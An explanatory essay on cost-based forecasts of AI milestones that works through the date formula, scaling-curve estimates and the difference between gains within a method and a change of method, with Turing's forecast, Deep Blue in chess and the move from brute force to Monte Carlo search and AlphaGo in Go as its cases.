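# AI forecasts that price the current method and miss a change of method

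## What a cost-based forecast is and how to check one

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing estimated that a computer with storage for about a billion binary digits could pass for a person in a short typed conversation. He expected such machines in about fifty years.

A cost-based forecast estimates what a given method needs to reach a goal, and then when somebody will be able to afford that amount. Researchers have made such forecasts for chess and Go, speech recognition and translation, protein structure and, more recently, AI that could do most human work. These forecasts are appealing because inventions are hard to predict, while the price of computing has fallen fairly steadily for decades and is easy to extrapolate. But they cover only the current method, and a different one may reach the goal first.

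### The date formula and its units

Besides a goal and a method, the forecast needs three numbers. R is the required amount: the computing, data or money that the method needs to reach the goal. S is the supply available today, and g is the factor by which that supply grows each year. After t years the supply is S × gᵗ. Setting this equal to R and solving for t gives the date:

t = log(R/S) / log(g)

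Turing thought that storage for 10 million digits was practicable with the techniques of 1950, so the gap R/S was a factor of 100. He gave no growth rate, but solving the formula for it shows that storage would have to grow by a little under 10 percent a year to close the gap in fifty years.

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the exponent to which ten must be raised to produce it, so the logarithm of a million is 6. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which makes a million-fold gap six orders of magnitude. Charts of computing nearly always use a logarithmic scale, on which the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100 and steady percentage growth makes a straight line. On this scale, the formula divides distance by speed.

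In an invented example, a method needs a million times more computing than anyone can now afford, and the affordable amount doubles every year. Doubling adds about 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, so closing a gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 20 years. If researchers also find ways to halve R, the computing the method requires, every year, the gap shrinks fourfold a year and closes in about 10 years. In general, if affordable computing grows by a factor g each year and R falls by a factor h, the number of years is the logarithm of the gap divided by log(g) + log(h). Forecasters often combine both gains into one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computing multiplied by the gain from better methods since a base year.

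Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated in November 2026, reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. It also expresses this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months and as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. AI chip performance per dollar has grown much more slowly, by 1.49× a year since 2023. The invented million-fold gap would close in under nine years at the faster rate and in about 35 at the slower one.

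Most of that difference comes from spending. Training costs have risen by 3.5× a year, according to Epoch AI, and if they kept rising at that rate until the gap closed, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost more than $4 trillion. A forecaster who picks the fast rate is therefore also forecasting budgets. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI recommends growth of 4–5× a year as a baseline for the future, before allowing for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

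Even a tenfold error in R moves the forecast date by only about 17 months with growth of 5× a year, or a little over three years with a doubling each year. A forecast can therefore land near the right year with a poor estimate of R, or even with the wrong method. In *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007), Feng-hsiung Hsu expected a brute-force Go machine within ten years, and his date was close although the method was wrong.

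The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos, 2019) counted only the operations that a network's mathematics requires and left out overhead such as working out memory addresses, so the count doesn't depend on the hardware. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed, and a gigaflop is a billion FLOP.

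### Where the required amount comes from

In the better forecasts, R comes from a measured curve. Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, used the finding that a network's error falls as a power of the amount of training data. For networks that predict the next word of a text, the exponent was −0.066. The best error at the time was 3.37 on the paper's scale, and the target was 2.48, close to the estimated limit for English. The data therefore had to grow by a factor of (3.37/2.48) raised to the power 1/0.066, or about 100. Because the exponent is so near zero, a 26 percent cut in error requires about a hundred times as much data, and a small change in the exponent changes the estimate considerably. With −0.060 in place of −0.066, the factor would be about 165.

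The network also had to grow by 23 times to absorb the extra text. One pass through the data would then take about 84 years on a single chip, or about 3 × 10²² FLOP as implied by the paper's figures. The paper's plan would cut the time to just over seven days by using 2,048 chips and a slimmed-down version of the same network.

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, took R from the published record instead, drawing on 1,058 research papers. They plotted error against computing with both axes logarithmic. On such a plot a straight line means a power law, and its slope gives the exponent. For ImageNet, a standard test in which a program names the object in a photograph, the hardware used in training grew roughly as the 14th power of performance. The best error rate was 11.5 percent. Reaching 5 percent means doing 2.3 times better, and 2.3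 to the 14th power is about 100,000. That put R at 10²⁸ FLOP, at a cost of some 100 billion dollars. (Their table prints 10¹⁹, because it counts in gigaflops, and a careless reader can go wrong by nine orders of magnitude.)

They also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about equally well but put the same target at 10³⁶ FLOP. The two reasonable curves differed by a factor of 100 million, or about 27 years at one doubling per year. A tenfold error in R has little effect on the formula's result, but extrapolating far beyond the data can produce much larger errors.

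### When a better method is a change of method

Methods improve all the time, but most improvements don't invalidate a cost-based forecast. An improvement within a method reduces the resources needed for a given level of performance by a roughly constant factor. A change of method introduces a technique with a different relation between resources and performance, so the old cost curve no longer applies. On a log-log plot of performance against resources, an improvement within a method shifts the line sideways, while a change of method usually changes its slope.

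*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of a clear change of method, from the LSTM to the Transformer, by training small language models of both designs. The LSTM is a recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and carries a running memory. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all the words of a passage to one another directly. At a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a modern Transformer. At a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much, and at the computing budgets of 2017 the gap was about 77 times. Because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, no single factor can correct a forecast based on the LSTM's curve. The larger figures are extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and are sensitive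 to the fitted slopes, but the curves do diverge within the range of the experiments.

In the same experiments, Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements within a method by reversing several refinements made to the Transformer since 2017, such as newer activation functions (the simple formulas applied at each unit of the network). Most of the individual changes they tested were worth less than a factor of two, and the old and new Transformers had nearly parallel curves. A forecaster can account for gains like these with h in the date formula.

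The 2019 forecast from Baidu shows how easily a forecast can miss a change of method. Hestness and colleagues estimated the resources recurrent networks would need to reach their language targets, and they advised hardware designers to give such networks more support, although the Transformer was already two years old. They acknowledged that changes in model structure are very hard to predict, which is one reason to base a forecast on the current method.

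Reasoning models are a borderline case. They are Transformers that developers train further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, so that they work through a problem at length before replying. An estimate cited by Gundlach and colleagues finds the gain equivalent to using about ten times as much computing in pretraining, the first training stage. A one-off gain of that size sounds like an improvement within a method, but each answer also costs much more to produce, so performance now depends on a resource that the old curve did not include. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss, the error measure behind many cost curves, can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the later reinforcement learning.

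The frontier on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has also risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, by 14 points a year against 6 for models of the older kind. Whether reasoning models should count as a change of method depends on what the forecast predicts. They don't affect a forecast of pretraining loss, but a forecast of what AI systems can do, if drawn from pretraining alone, needs a new curve because reasoning models come close enough to a change of method.

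### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who quote a cost-based forecast often confuse three statements: "this method would need R", "somebody will reach the goal in year t", and "the goal is out of reach". Each statement needs different evidence, and different events would refute it.

The claim "this method would need R" is about that method's cost curve. It can remain true even after another method has reached the goal with a thousandth of R, because only results from the original method are evidence for or against it.

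To get from a cost estimate to "somebody will reach the goal in year t", a forecaster has to add a growth rate for the supply and assume that no cheaper method appears before then. Forecasters usually leave that assumption unstated. Without it, the calculation supports only the claim that t is the latest likely date, provided the current method keeps working.

"The goal is out of reach" is by far the strongest of them, because it covers every method, including those nobody has invented yet. A large R shows only that the current method cannot reach the goal at any plausible budget, and people tend to leave out "the current method" when they repeat the result.

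Thompson and colleagues took some care to keep these apart. They gave R for each target but no dates, and wrote that they did not expect anyone to spend such amounts. They concluded that deep learning could not hit the targets on current trends, and that it would need "fundamental rearchitecting" or a move to other kinds of machine learning. Citing their 10²⁸ FLOP as proof that computers will never get ImageNet errors down to 5 percent is therefore a misreading, because the paper called for new methods and did not predict that none would come.

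### Five questions for any forecast

A forecast can get the year right even if every assumption behind it was wrong, so checking an old forecast means checking the date and the assumptions separately. This can be done with five questions, illustrated here with Turing's forecast.

1. What exactly was the goal? Turing's was unusually precise. After five minutes of questioning, an average interrogator should have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the machine from the person. Had the goal been "a machine that thinks", people would still be arguing over whether anyone had met it.

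2. Which method did the forecaster price? Turing priced a program written by hand. At a thousand digits a day, he reckoned, sixty programmers might finish the job in fifty years. He thought a quicker way desirable, and suggested building a simple machine and teaching it as one teaches a child.

3. How did the forecaster obtain R? The billion digits came from guesses about the brain. Estimates of its storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ digits; Turing favoured the low end and supposed that most of it held visual impressions. He had no measured curve linking storage to the quality of conversation, which makes this R much weaker than one taken from a learning curve.

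4. Did the forecaster state a bound, a date or a call for new methods? Turing gave a date, and put a call for a new method beside it. Later readers mostly remember the date.

5. What reached the goal, when and at what cost? Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time and then say which was which. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, as the human 73 percent of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, managed 56 percent. Turing's threshold required only 30. ELIZA, a hand-written program from the 1960s, fell short at 23 percent, though it is far smaller than the program Turing had in mind.

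The machines that passed had learned from text, so the method was closer to Turing's child machine than to his sixty programmers. His storage estimate was far too low. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at the common 16 binary digits each fill about 6,500 times the storage he allowed. An ordinary home computer had a billion digits of memory by around 2000, so the storage he forecast arrived on time, but the first clear demonstration of the goal came about 25 years later. A cost-based date is a safe upper bound only if R is high enough, and Turing's was probably too low.

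## Chess: a cost curve that held

Turing had to guess how much storage a conversation would require, but from the early 1980s chess programmers had measurements of how much stronger a program became as it searched further ahead. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It used the same method of searching ahead, and its speed was close to what its designers had calculated it would need.

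### Full-width search and pruning

A full-width program examines every legal move in a position, every reply to each of those moves, and so on down to a fixed depth, measured in plies (a ply is one move by one player). At the last ply, the program scores each position with a formula called an evaluation function, which counts the pieces (a pawn is worth one point, a knight or bishop three) and adjusts for features such as the safety of the king. The program then works backwards, taking the highest score available on its own moves and the lowest on the opponent's, because a good opponent would choose that. This procedure, called minimax, gives each possible first move a value, and the program plays the move with the highest value.

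A typical chess position offers about 38 moves, so searching 12 plies ahead leads to 38¹², or about 10¹⁹, positions. Alpha-beta pruning greatly reduces that number without changing the answer. Suppose the program has established that move A keeps the game level, then finds that the opponent can reply to move B by winning its queen. The program must check all its own answers to that reply, in case one rescues the position. If none does, B is worse than A, and the program can skip the opponent's other replies. With good move ordering, the program therefore needs to try only one move at roughly every second ply. The number of positions falls to about its square root, and each extra ply multiplies the work by about six instead of 38. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, put the 12-ply figure at about 4 billion in his IEEE Spectrum article (38⁶ is nearer 3 billion).

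The saving depends on trying good moves early. A program that always tried the worst move first would save nothing, as Hsu (1999) explains in his description of the chips.

A program that searches to a fixed depth may stop in the middle of an exchange and count a captured knight as a gain when the opponent can recapture on the next move. Programmers added quiescence search, which follows captures until the position settles. Hsu cites an early measurement in which this improved play as much as searching four extra plies. It multiplied the number of positions searched by only two to four, whereas four extra plies would have multiplied it by up to a thousand.

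### Two ten-year bets and the end of selective search

In 1950, Claude Shannon described full-width search, which considers every legal move, but thought it impractical because looking three moves ahead for each side meant examining about a billion positions. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), most programmers of the 1950s and 1960s took his advice and wrote selective programs. These used rules of thumb to pick a few promising moves and looked further only at those, much as a strong human player does.

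Herbert Simon, who had helped to write one of these programs, made the most famous forecast of the period in a lecture in November 1957. It was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. He predicted that a computer would win the world chess title within a decade, provided the rules let it compete, according to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, an entry in an online record of AI predictions. It took forty years. Simon gave a date but no estimate of the computing required, so there is no calculation to check.

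In 1968 David Levy, an International Master, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and he won the bet. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* give the score of the deciding match, against the program Chess 4.7, as 4.5 to 1.5, and note that the game he lost was a computer's first win over a master. Levy beat the program Cray Blitz 4–0 in 1984 and lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, in 1989.

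The program Levy played in 1978 already used the new method, full-width search. Selective programs had stalled at the level of an ordinary tournament player, rated 1400 to 1600, because people choose candidate moves by recognising patterns and nobody could write that skill down as rules. In the 1960s, a full-width program from Moscow had beaten a selective one from MIT in a nine-month match by telegraph. In the 1970s, David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University moved their Chess 4.x programs to full-width search. On a Cyber 176 supercomputer, Chess 4.5 reached the level of a strong amateur, more than 200 rating points above its level on its usual machine, which was ten times slower.

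The switch away from selective search was a change of method in the strict sense, because it altered how much extra computing improved play. According to Hsu's IEEE Spectrum article, faster hardware began to bring a measurable benefit with the switch. A forecaster who had fitted a curve to the selective programs of 1965 would have had little reason to expect a champion program, however fast the hardware became.

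### What a ply was worth

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. In the version Regan gives in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated x points higher can expect to score a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−x/400)) of the points. A lead of 200 rating points gives an expected score of about 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 percent.

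Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories used this scale to measure the value of searching deeper. He had built a chess machine called Belle with Joe Condon, and he made it play against copies of itself that searched one ply less. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects the results. In 1982, at depths of 3 to 8 plies, each extra ply was worth an average of 246 points over 100 games. A second experiment with Condon in 1983 covered depths of 4 to 9 plies over 300 games and gave an average of 217 points. Other teams later got 195 to 232 points with four other programs. Hsu's range was 200 to 300.

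Each additional ply requires about six times as much searching, so 200 points per ply comes to about 77 points per doubling of speed, or roughly 260 for a tenfold increase. This conversion made it possible to estimate how much more computing speed a given rating gain would require.

Heinz points out that none of the early experiments behind it had enough games to establish the differences reliably. Thompson's matches were only 20 games long, and under Heinz's formula a 75 percent score over 20 games is compatible with a true advantage of between about 40 and 480 points. The agreement between different programs is better evidence for an average near 200 than any one match, but it is weak evidence on whether the gain shrinks with depth. To test that, Heinz had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at 5 to 12 plies. The gain did shrink, though Deep Blue had already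 won by then.

### The forecasts against the result

Expert intuition was not much help at the time. Kasparov answered "No way" when asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000. Ten months later Deep Thought, a computer built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen.

The Deep Thought team then used the curve to forecast its next machine. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, planned to go from 750,000 positions a second to a billion by running 1,000 new chips in parallel. If the relation between speed and strength held, the machine would play at a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought and 500 above Kasparov's record rating. They thought speed alone would make it a serious challenger, and that with other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps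 as soon as 1992".

A French critic pointed out that a player rated 500 points above Kasparov would do far more than challenge him. Alliot (1990) passed the complaint on to an internet discussion group in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, and Hsu replied that the 3400 figure was "simple minded extrapolation" and that the team had reservations about it.

Hans Berliner's group at the same university, which had built the rival machine Hitech, drew the opposite conclusion from its own self-play experiments. In a 1990 paper that Regan quotes, the group wrote that greater search depth without more chess knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Murray Campbell co-wrote both papers.

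Robinson (1995), in *Speculation*, made a third forecast, starting from the state of computer chess in 1990. Faster chips would multiply search speed by 30 and parallel processing by another 250, making 3.75 billion positions a second "not out of the question within five years". Above a rating of 2500, Robinson allowed only 40 points per doubling of speed, about half the usual rate, and still forecast a rating near 3000.

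The team's later, more modest calculation stands up best. In *Deep Blue System Overview*, Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995) started from the match Deep Thought lost to Kasparov in 1989. Deep Thought's rating was about 350 points below Kasparov's, and they added 200 points because he had studied its games beforehand. At 200 points per ply, closing the 550-point gap meant searching about three plies deeper, which required 6³, or 216, times the speed. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second, so the new machine would have to search at least 150 million.

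Deep Blue had 480 chips in 1997, each searching 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Their combined peak was about a billion, but communication delays and uneven sharing of the work cut the sustained speed to about 200 million. That was enough to search about 12 plies deep in every line and up to 40 in forcing ones. The machine won its match 3.5 to 2.5. An earlier version, about half as fast, had lost 4 to 2 the year before.

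So R was about right, at least for beating a Kasparov who had prepared. The 3400 forecast looks worse. At the speed Deep Blue actually reached, the same slope gives a rating about 320 points above Kasparov's, which should have earned more than five points out of six. Deep Blue scored three and a half, the expected result for a lead of about 60. Allowing 200 points for Kasparov's preparation removes most of the discrepancy, but that allowance was a judgement, and a six-game match is far too short to confirm it.

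The forecast dates were too early. The Deep Thought team's date of 1992 was off by five years. Deep Blue was still nearly 20 times slower in 1997 than the speed Robinson had forecast for 1995. Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery had predicted a computer champion within four years, according to COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), and missed by about three. The Deep Thought team missed mainly because computing speed grew more slowly than planned. Its 1990 plan required a speed-up of more than a thousandfold in about two years, but the team achieved about 270-fold in seven, or 2.2-fold a year. The new chip took over three years to design, compared with about six months for its predecessor, and the finished machine had fewer than half the planned number of chips.

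### Why extrapolation worked here

Chess forecasters could measure current performance and their target on the same scale, which is possible for few goals in AI. Kasparov had a rating, and Deep Thought had earned one by playing people in tournaments, so forecasters could calculate the gap between them. An error of 100 points in that gap would have changed the required speed by a factor of about 2.4, or roughly one year of progress at the rate the team achieved.

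The slope mattered more, because at Robinson's 40 points per doubling, closing a 550-point gap takes nearly 10 billion positions a second instead of 150 million, a speed that growth of 2.2 times a year would have reached around 2002. The curve did flatten eventually. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that the accepted value of a doubling had fallen from about 50 points to nearer 30 over the previous decade. Deep Blue's designers were fortunate that the champion was only three plies beyond a machine they already had. They extended a measured line a short distance, whereas the ImageNet estimates in the previous section extrapolated over many orders of magnitude.

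Hardware also left some room for error, because chips improved predictably and full-width search could use many of them at once, though not very efficiently. Hsu wrote afterwards that anyone willing to pay could have built a machine more than a hundred times faster from the same chips, since IBM had already installed a computer with over 4,000 processors, while Deep Blue used 30. If R had been ten times too low, more spending on hardware could have made up the difference.

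Everyone who used the curve applied it to full-width search after that method had replaced selective search, and no other method replaced full-width search before 1997.

### How much of the gain came from speed

After the match, Simon disputed the idea that speed had won it. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), he and Toshinori Munakata noted that Deep Blue had only doubled its speed since its defeat in 1996. They estimated that each extra ply multiplied the search by four or five, so doubling the speed added at most half a ply. Yet the grandmasters who watched saw a different kind of play. Simon and Munakata attributed most of the improvement to chess knowledge: a large library of openings, better evaluation, and the ability to weigh the same feature differently in different kinds of position.

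Half a ply is worth about 100 rating points at the old rate, while the change in the match score corresponds to about 180. If these figures are accurate, knowledge accounts for a little under half of the gain. But the two matches had only twelve games in total, too few to settle how much knowledge contributed.

The designers' choices are better evidence. For the 1997 chip, Hsu prioritized chess knowledge over speed, and the team passed up a further two- to fourfold speed-up to spend its programming time on knowledge. Hoekenga reports that the evaluation function considered up to 8,000 features, most of which the team programmed by hand with advice from grandmasters.

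Search had become more selective too. Deep Thought used singular extensions, a rule for looking deeper wherever a player has only one good reply. Deep Thought and Hitech both played well above the level that Belle's curve implied for their speed, and Hsu and colleagues suggested in 1995 that selectivity was one reason. Thompson's self-play experiments isolate the effect of depth, because the two opponents are otherwise identical. A line through the ratings of successive machines also includes their builders' other improvements, so it will look steeper than the return on speed alone.

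The objection is right about the causes of the victory, and it means that a faster Deep Thought might not have won. It weakens the forecast less, because the 1990 forecast explicitly relied on improvements such as better evaluation and extra depth in selected lines to get from a serious challenge to a win. These were improvements within a method that still searched every move to a basic depth. In the long run, such improvements also made the special hardware unnecessary, since *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that the later program Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating on a desktop computer from 1994.

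### Neural evaluation after the goal

Deep Thought already derived part of its evaluation from data. Its designers chose about 120 features, and a fitting procedure set their weights by comparing the machine's move selections with the moves played in 900 master games. In 1990 the fitted evaluation was still weaker than the hand-tuned formulas of the best commercial programs.

Neural networks later automated the choice of features as well. *CHESS*, Schaeffer's slide history marking fifty years of computer chess championships, includes the shift from hand-made to automated evaluation and lists NNUE among its techniques. NNUE is a small neural network that is fast enough to evaluate positions inside an ordinary alpha-beta search, so it can replace a program's hand-written evaluation formula while leaving most of the program unchanged.

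DeepMind's AlphaZero went further by learning its evaluation entirely from playing against itself. In 2017 it beat Stockfish, then a leading program with a hand-written evaluation, by 64 points to 36. *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts that margin at only about 100 Elo points. At 30 points per doubling of speed, a conventional program would have needed to run about ten times faster to match that gain. Machines had already been stronger than the world champion for years, so the new method came too late to affect any forecast of when they would overtake him.

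## Go: a forecast with nearly the right date and the wrong method

In an October 2007 IEEE Spectrum article, ten years after Deep Blue's victory, Feng-hsiung Hsu made a similar calculation for Go. He argued that a machine built on Deep Blue's principles could reach world-champion level within ten years. A computer beat one of the world's best players in March 2016 and the top-ranked player in May 2017, but it used a different method, and nobody built the machine Hsu had in mind.

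Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2007 the best programs still lost to good human players.

### The outlook in 1997

A few weeks after Deep Blue's match, the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat humans at Go. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) quotes his reason, which was that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. That was a fair description of the programs of 1997, but it didn't include how fast they were improving, so it couldn't support a date.

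In the same article David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest programs, called brute-force search "completely and utterly worthless for Go". He thought a program had to play "smart like a person". His program recognised some 1,100 patterns and used them, along with about 200 strategic ideas, to narrow the 200 or so legal moves in a typical position to five or ten. Chess programmers had given up this kind of selective search twenty years earlier.

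The New York Times also calculated that looking 14 moves ahead in Go would mean examining about 10¹⁶ positions even after pruning, which would take a machine as fast as Deep Blue a year and a half per move. To do it in three minutes, a machine would have to be about 280,000 times faster. If speed doubled every year, that would take 18 years, which gives a date of 2015, almost the right year. The newspaper didn't draw this conclusion, and it had good reason not to, because the calculation leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Nobody could write a formula for judging which of those 10¹⁶ positions were good.

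### Hsu's calculation

Hsu did account for the computation needed to judge positions, but he started with the size of the search. Go offers at least 200 moves a turn, and he wrote that looking 12 plies ahead, as Deep Blue did in chess, might seem to require a million times Deep Blue's speed. That figure fits his remark that Go has nearly ten times as many moves per turn as chess. With 200 moves for Go and the 38 he used for chess, the required speed would be nearer 21,000 times Deep Blue's.

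Hsu proposed shrinking the search by adding null-move pruning to the alpha-beta pruning that Deep Blue used. The program simulates passing, so that the opponent moves twice in a row. If a shallow search shows that the program's position is still good, it stops analysing that line. Hsu estimated that doing this repeatedly would cut the effective number of moves per ply to about the fourth root of the number of legal moves. For Go that is less than four, compared with about six for Deep Blue in chess. A machine no faster than Deep Blue could then look 12 plies ahead.

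Judging the positions at the end of the search took much more computation. A Go program has to work out which groups of stones will survive, and Hsu estimated that doing this for one group could take a search of 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions. A typical game may have more than ten such groups at once, and each can affect its neighbours, so in the worst case the numbers of positions multiply to 1,000,000¹⁰, or 10⁶⁰.

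His answer was caching, in which the program stores the result of a local fight and reuses it until a new stone changes the situation. He thought it "conceivable" that, with enough reuse, evaluating the whole board would take no more computation than settling one group. At the upper end of his range, the machine needed to evaluate a million times as many positions as Deep Blue, which evaluated 200 million a second, so it needed about 2 × 10¹⁴ a second.

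He found the million in three hardware gains of a hundredfold each. The evidence behind his figures varied a good deal:

| Step | Hsu's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moves per turn | At least 200 | Size of the board and length of a typical game |
| Alpha-beta pruning | Square root of the moves per turn | Mathematics and long use in chess |
| Null-move pruning | Fourth root of the moves per turn | Experiments in chess |
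| Settling one group | 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions | Estimate without published measurements |
| Evaluating the whole board | The same | Guess that caching would work |
| One modern chip | 100 times Deep Blue | Engineering estimate |
| 480 such chips | Another 100 times | Consistent with Deep Blue's losses from parallel running |
| Ten years of better chips | Another 100 times | Industry trend |
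| Depth needed to beat a champion | 12 plies | Assumption that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players |

Hsu was a chip designer, and his hardware estimates were the strongest part of the forecast. The weakest part was his guess about caching, because without caching one evaluation could require searching 10⁶⁰ positions instead of 10⁶. Experiments in chess had measured how much an extra ply improved play, but Hsu had no equivalent for Go because there was no strong brute-force Go program to test.

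Only the last hundredfold gain required waiting. The other two would have given two trillion positions a second with chip technology that was just entering production. Hsu's "gut feeling" was that one trillion would be enough, with some optimisation, so by his estimate a well-funded team could have started building at once. At the lower end of his range for evaluation, 1,000 positions, the machine needed only 200 billion a second. Hsu's figures were therefore consistent with dates from almost immediately to 2017, and the ten-year date matches the most computationally demanding case.

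### The case against brute force

Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post in reply, criticized the evaluation step. Hsu had written that a program must calculate several moves ahead to be sure a stone is safe. The post objected that this is as hard as the original problem. It also argued that distant parts of a Go board affect each other so much that a program would spend a lot of time checking which cached results were still valid. It considered Monte Carlo methods, which evaluate a position by playing random games from it, the most promising alternative.

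Hsu wrote that Go programmers belittled brute force just as chess experts had forty years earlier, before it succeeded in chess. The comparison was a reasonable argument for trying brute force in Go, but one precedent from another game couldn't replace the missing measurements. He also considered Monte Carlo methods but expected them to play no significant part in beating the best players.

### Monte Carlo tree search

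The Monte Carlo approach replaces the evaluation formula with random games. Starting from the position being evaluated, the program plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends, when it is easy to tell who won. After many such games, or playouts, the share of wins gives a rough value for the position. Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program of this kind in 1993, but Coulom, in *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*, recalls that it was "not taken seriously".

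Simple random sampling is expensive because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of playouts. Estimating one move's winning rate to within about a percentage point takes some 10,000 playouts, and the program would spend most of its time on bad moves. In 2006 the French researcher Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a search tree that grows mainly where the results look good. Other researchers published a widely used version, UCT, in the same year. It gives each move the score

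W/N + c × √(log t / N)

where N is the number of playouts that began with the move, W is the number of those it won, and t is the number of playouts for all moves together. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves with few playouts, whose true value is still uncertain, and the constant c sets the balance between them.

Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, illustrates the rule with three moves that have won 4 of 9, 2 of 6 and 14 of 15 playouts. With c set to 1 and natural logarithms, their scores are 1.06, 1.09 and 1.41. One step of the algorithm then goes as follows:

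1. The program chooses the move with 14 wins. It applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, and so on down the tree, until it reaches a position at the edge.
2. It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
3. It adds the result to the counts of every move on the path. After a win, the chosen move has 15 wins from 16 playouts.
4. It adds one new position to the tree and starts again from the top.

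If the leading move lost its next six playouts, its score would drop to 1.08. The program would then try the move with 2 wins from 6, now at 1.11, even though that move started with the lowest winning rate of the three. Bad luck in a few early playouts can't permanently rule out a good move. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most wins. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* (2014), 65,000 wins from 100,000 playouts is a safer basis than 7 from 10.

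Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, first played on a 9-by-9 board. It won 25 percent of its games against the conventional program GNU Go with four minutes per game and 36 percent with sixteen, so extra computing time helped. Even Coulom underestimated the method, writing in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that searching the whole board this way did "not seem reasonable" on the full 19-by-19 grid. A year later, the Monte Carlo program MoGo won a computer tournament on that grid.

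This change of method removed the item that required the most computation in Hsu's estimate. Gelly and colleagues (2012) report in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* that the strongest conventional programs ranked at 6 kyu on a popular Go server, while the best Monte Carlo program had reached 4 dan, nine ranks higher. Each rank is worth about one handicap stone, an extra stone that the weaker player places before the game starts. The Monte Carlo program was in the top 5 percent of the server's ranked players.

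### The ten-year estimates of 2014

In early 2014 Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Norimoto Yoda with a four-stone handicap. Coulom guessed afterwards that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players without a handicap. When the London company DeepMind announced its program AlphaGo less than two years later, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that experts had expected this to take at least another ten years. Irpan (2016) traced the claim in the press coverage to Coulom's remark, and considered AlphaGo impressive but not surprising.

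Coulom had some reason for caution, because the rapid gains that followed the introduction of Monte Carlo methods had slowed. Still, the handicaps suggested a shorter wait. MoGo needed nine stones to beat a professional in 2008 and seven in 2009, and Zen, another Monte Carlo program, needed six in 2010. A straight line from nine stones in 2008 to four in 2014 reaches zero around 2019. The line is only a rough guide because the opponents differed in strength, but drawing it required no knowledge of neural networks.

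### AlphaGo's two networks

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added neural networks to guide it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two main kinds of network. A policy network estimates how likely each legal move is to be good, so that the search can concentrate on a few moves. A value network estimates who will win from a given position.

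The team first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games by strong amateurs. It predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. A copy then improved by playing against previous versions of itself. Without searching ahead, this copy won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, a Monte Carlo program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 percent against Pachi, so there was already published evidence that networks could play Go, though not this well.

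To train the value network, the team generated another 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself. Training on many positions from the same game had caused the network to memorise outcomes. One evaluation by the finished network was nearly as accurate as playing out many games with the strong policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

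During a search, AlphaGo adds a bonus to each move's average result. The bonus is larger for moves the policy network favours and shrinks as the program explores them. At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. This mixture beat versions that used only one of the two, although the version with only the value network still surpassed every earlier program.

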